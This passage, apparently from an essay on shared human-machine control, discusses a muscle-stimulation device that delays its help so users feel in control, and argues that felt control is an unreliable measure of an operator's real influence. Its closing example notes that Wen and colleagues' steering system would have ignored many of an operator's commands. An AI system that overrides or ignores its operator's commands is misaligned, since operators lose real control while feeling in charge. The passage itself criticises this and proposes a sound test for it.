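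A designer can adjust the user's feeling of control separately from how much the device helps. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Cimolino and Graham, 2022) describes a device by Kasahara and colleagues that helps the user catch a falling ruler by stimulating the muscles in their forearm. It can close the hand before the user has noticed the ruler falling, which makes the action feel like someone else's. Kasahara and colleagues therefore delayed the stimulation slightly, so that the user still catches the ruler faster than they could alone but feels that they did it themselves.

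This may make a device more pleasant to use, but it also makes the user's feeling of control a less reliable sign of their actual influence. To measure an operator's influence, a designer should test what happens when the operator wants something the agent does not expect. For example, Wen and colleagues could have asked their students to steer to a different corner when they were halfway to the square. The computer would have ignored many of the commands needed to get there.
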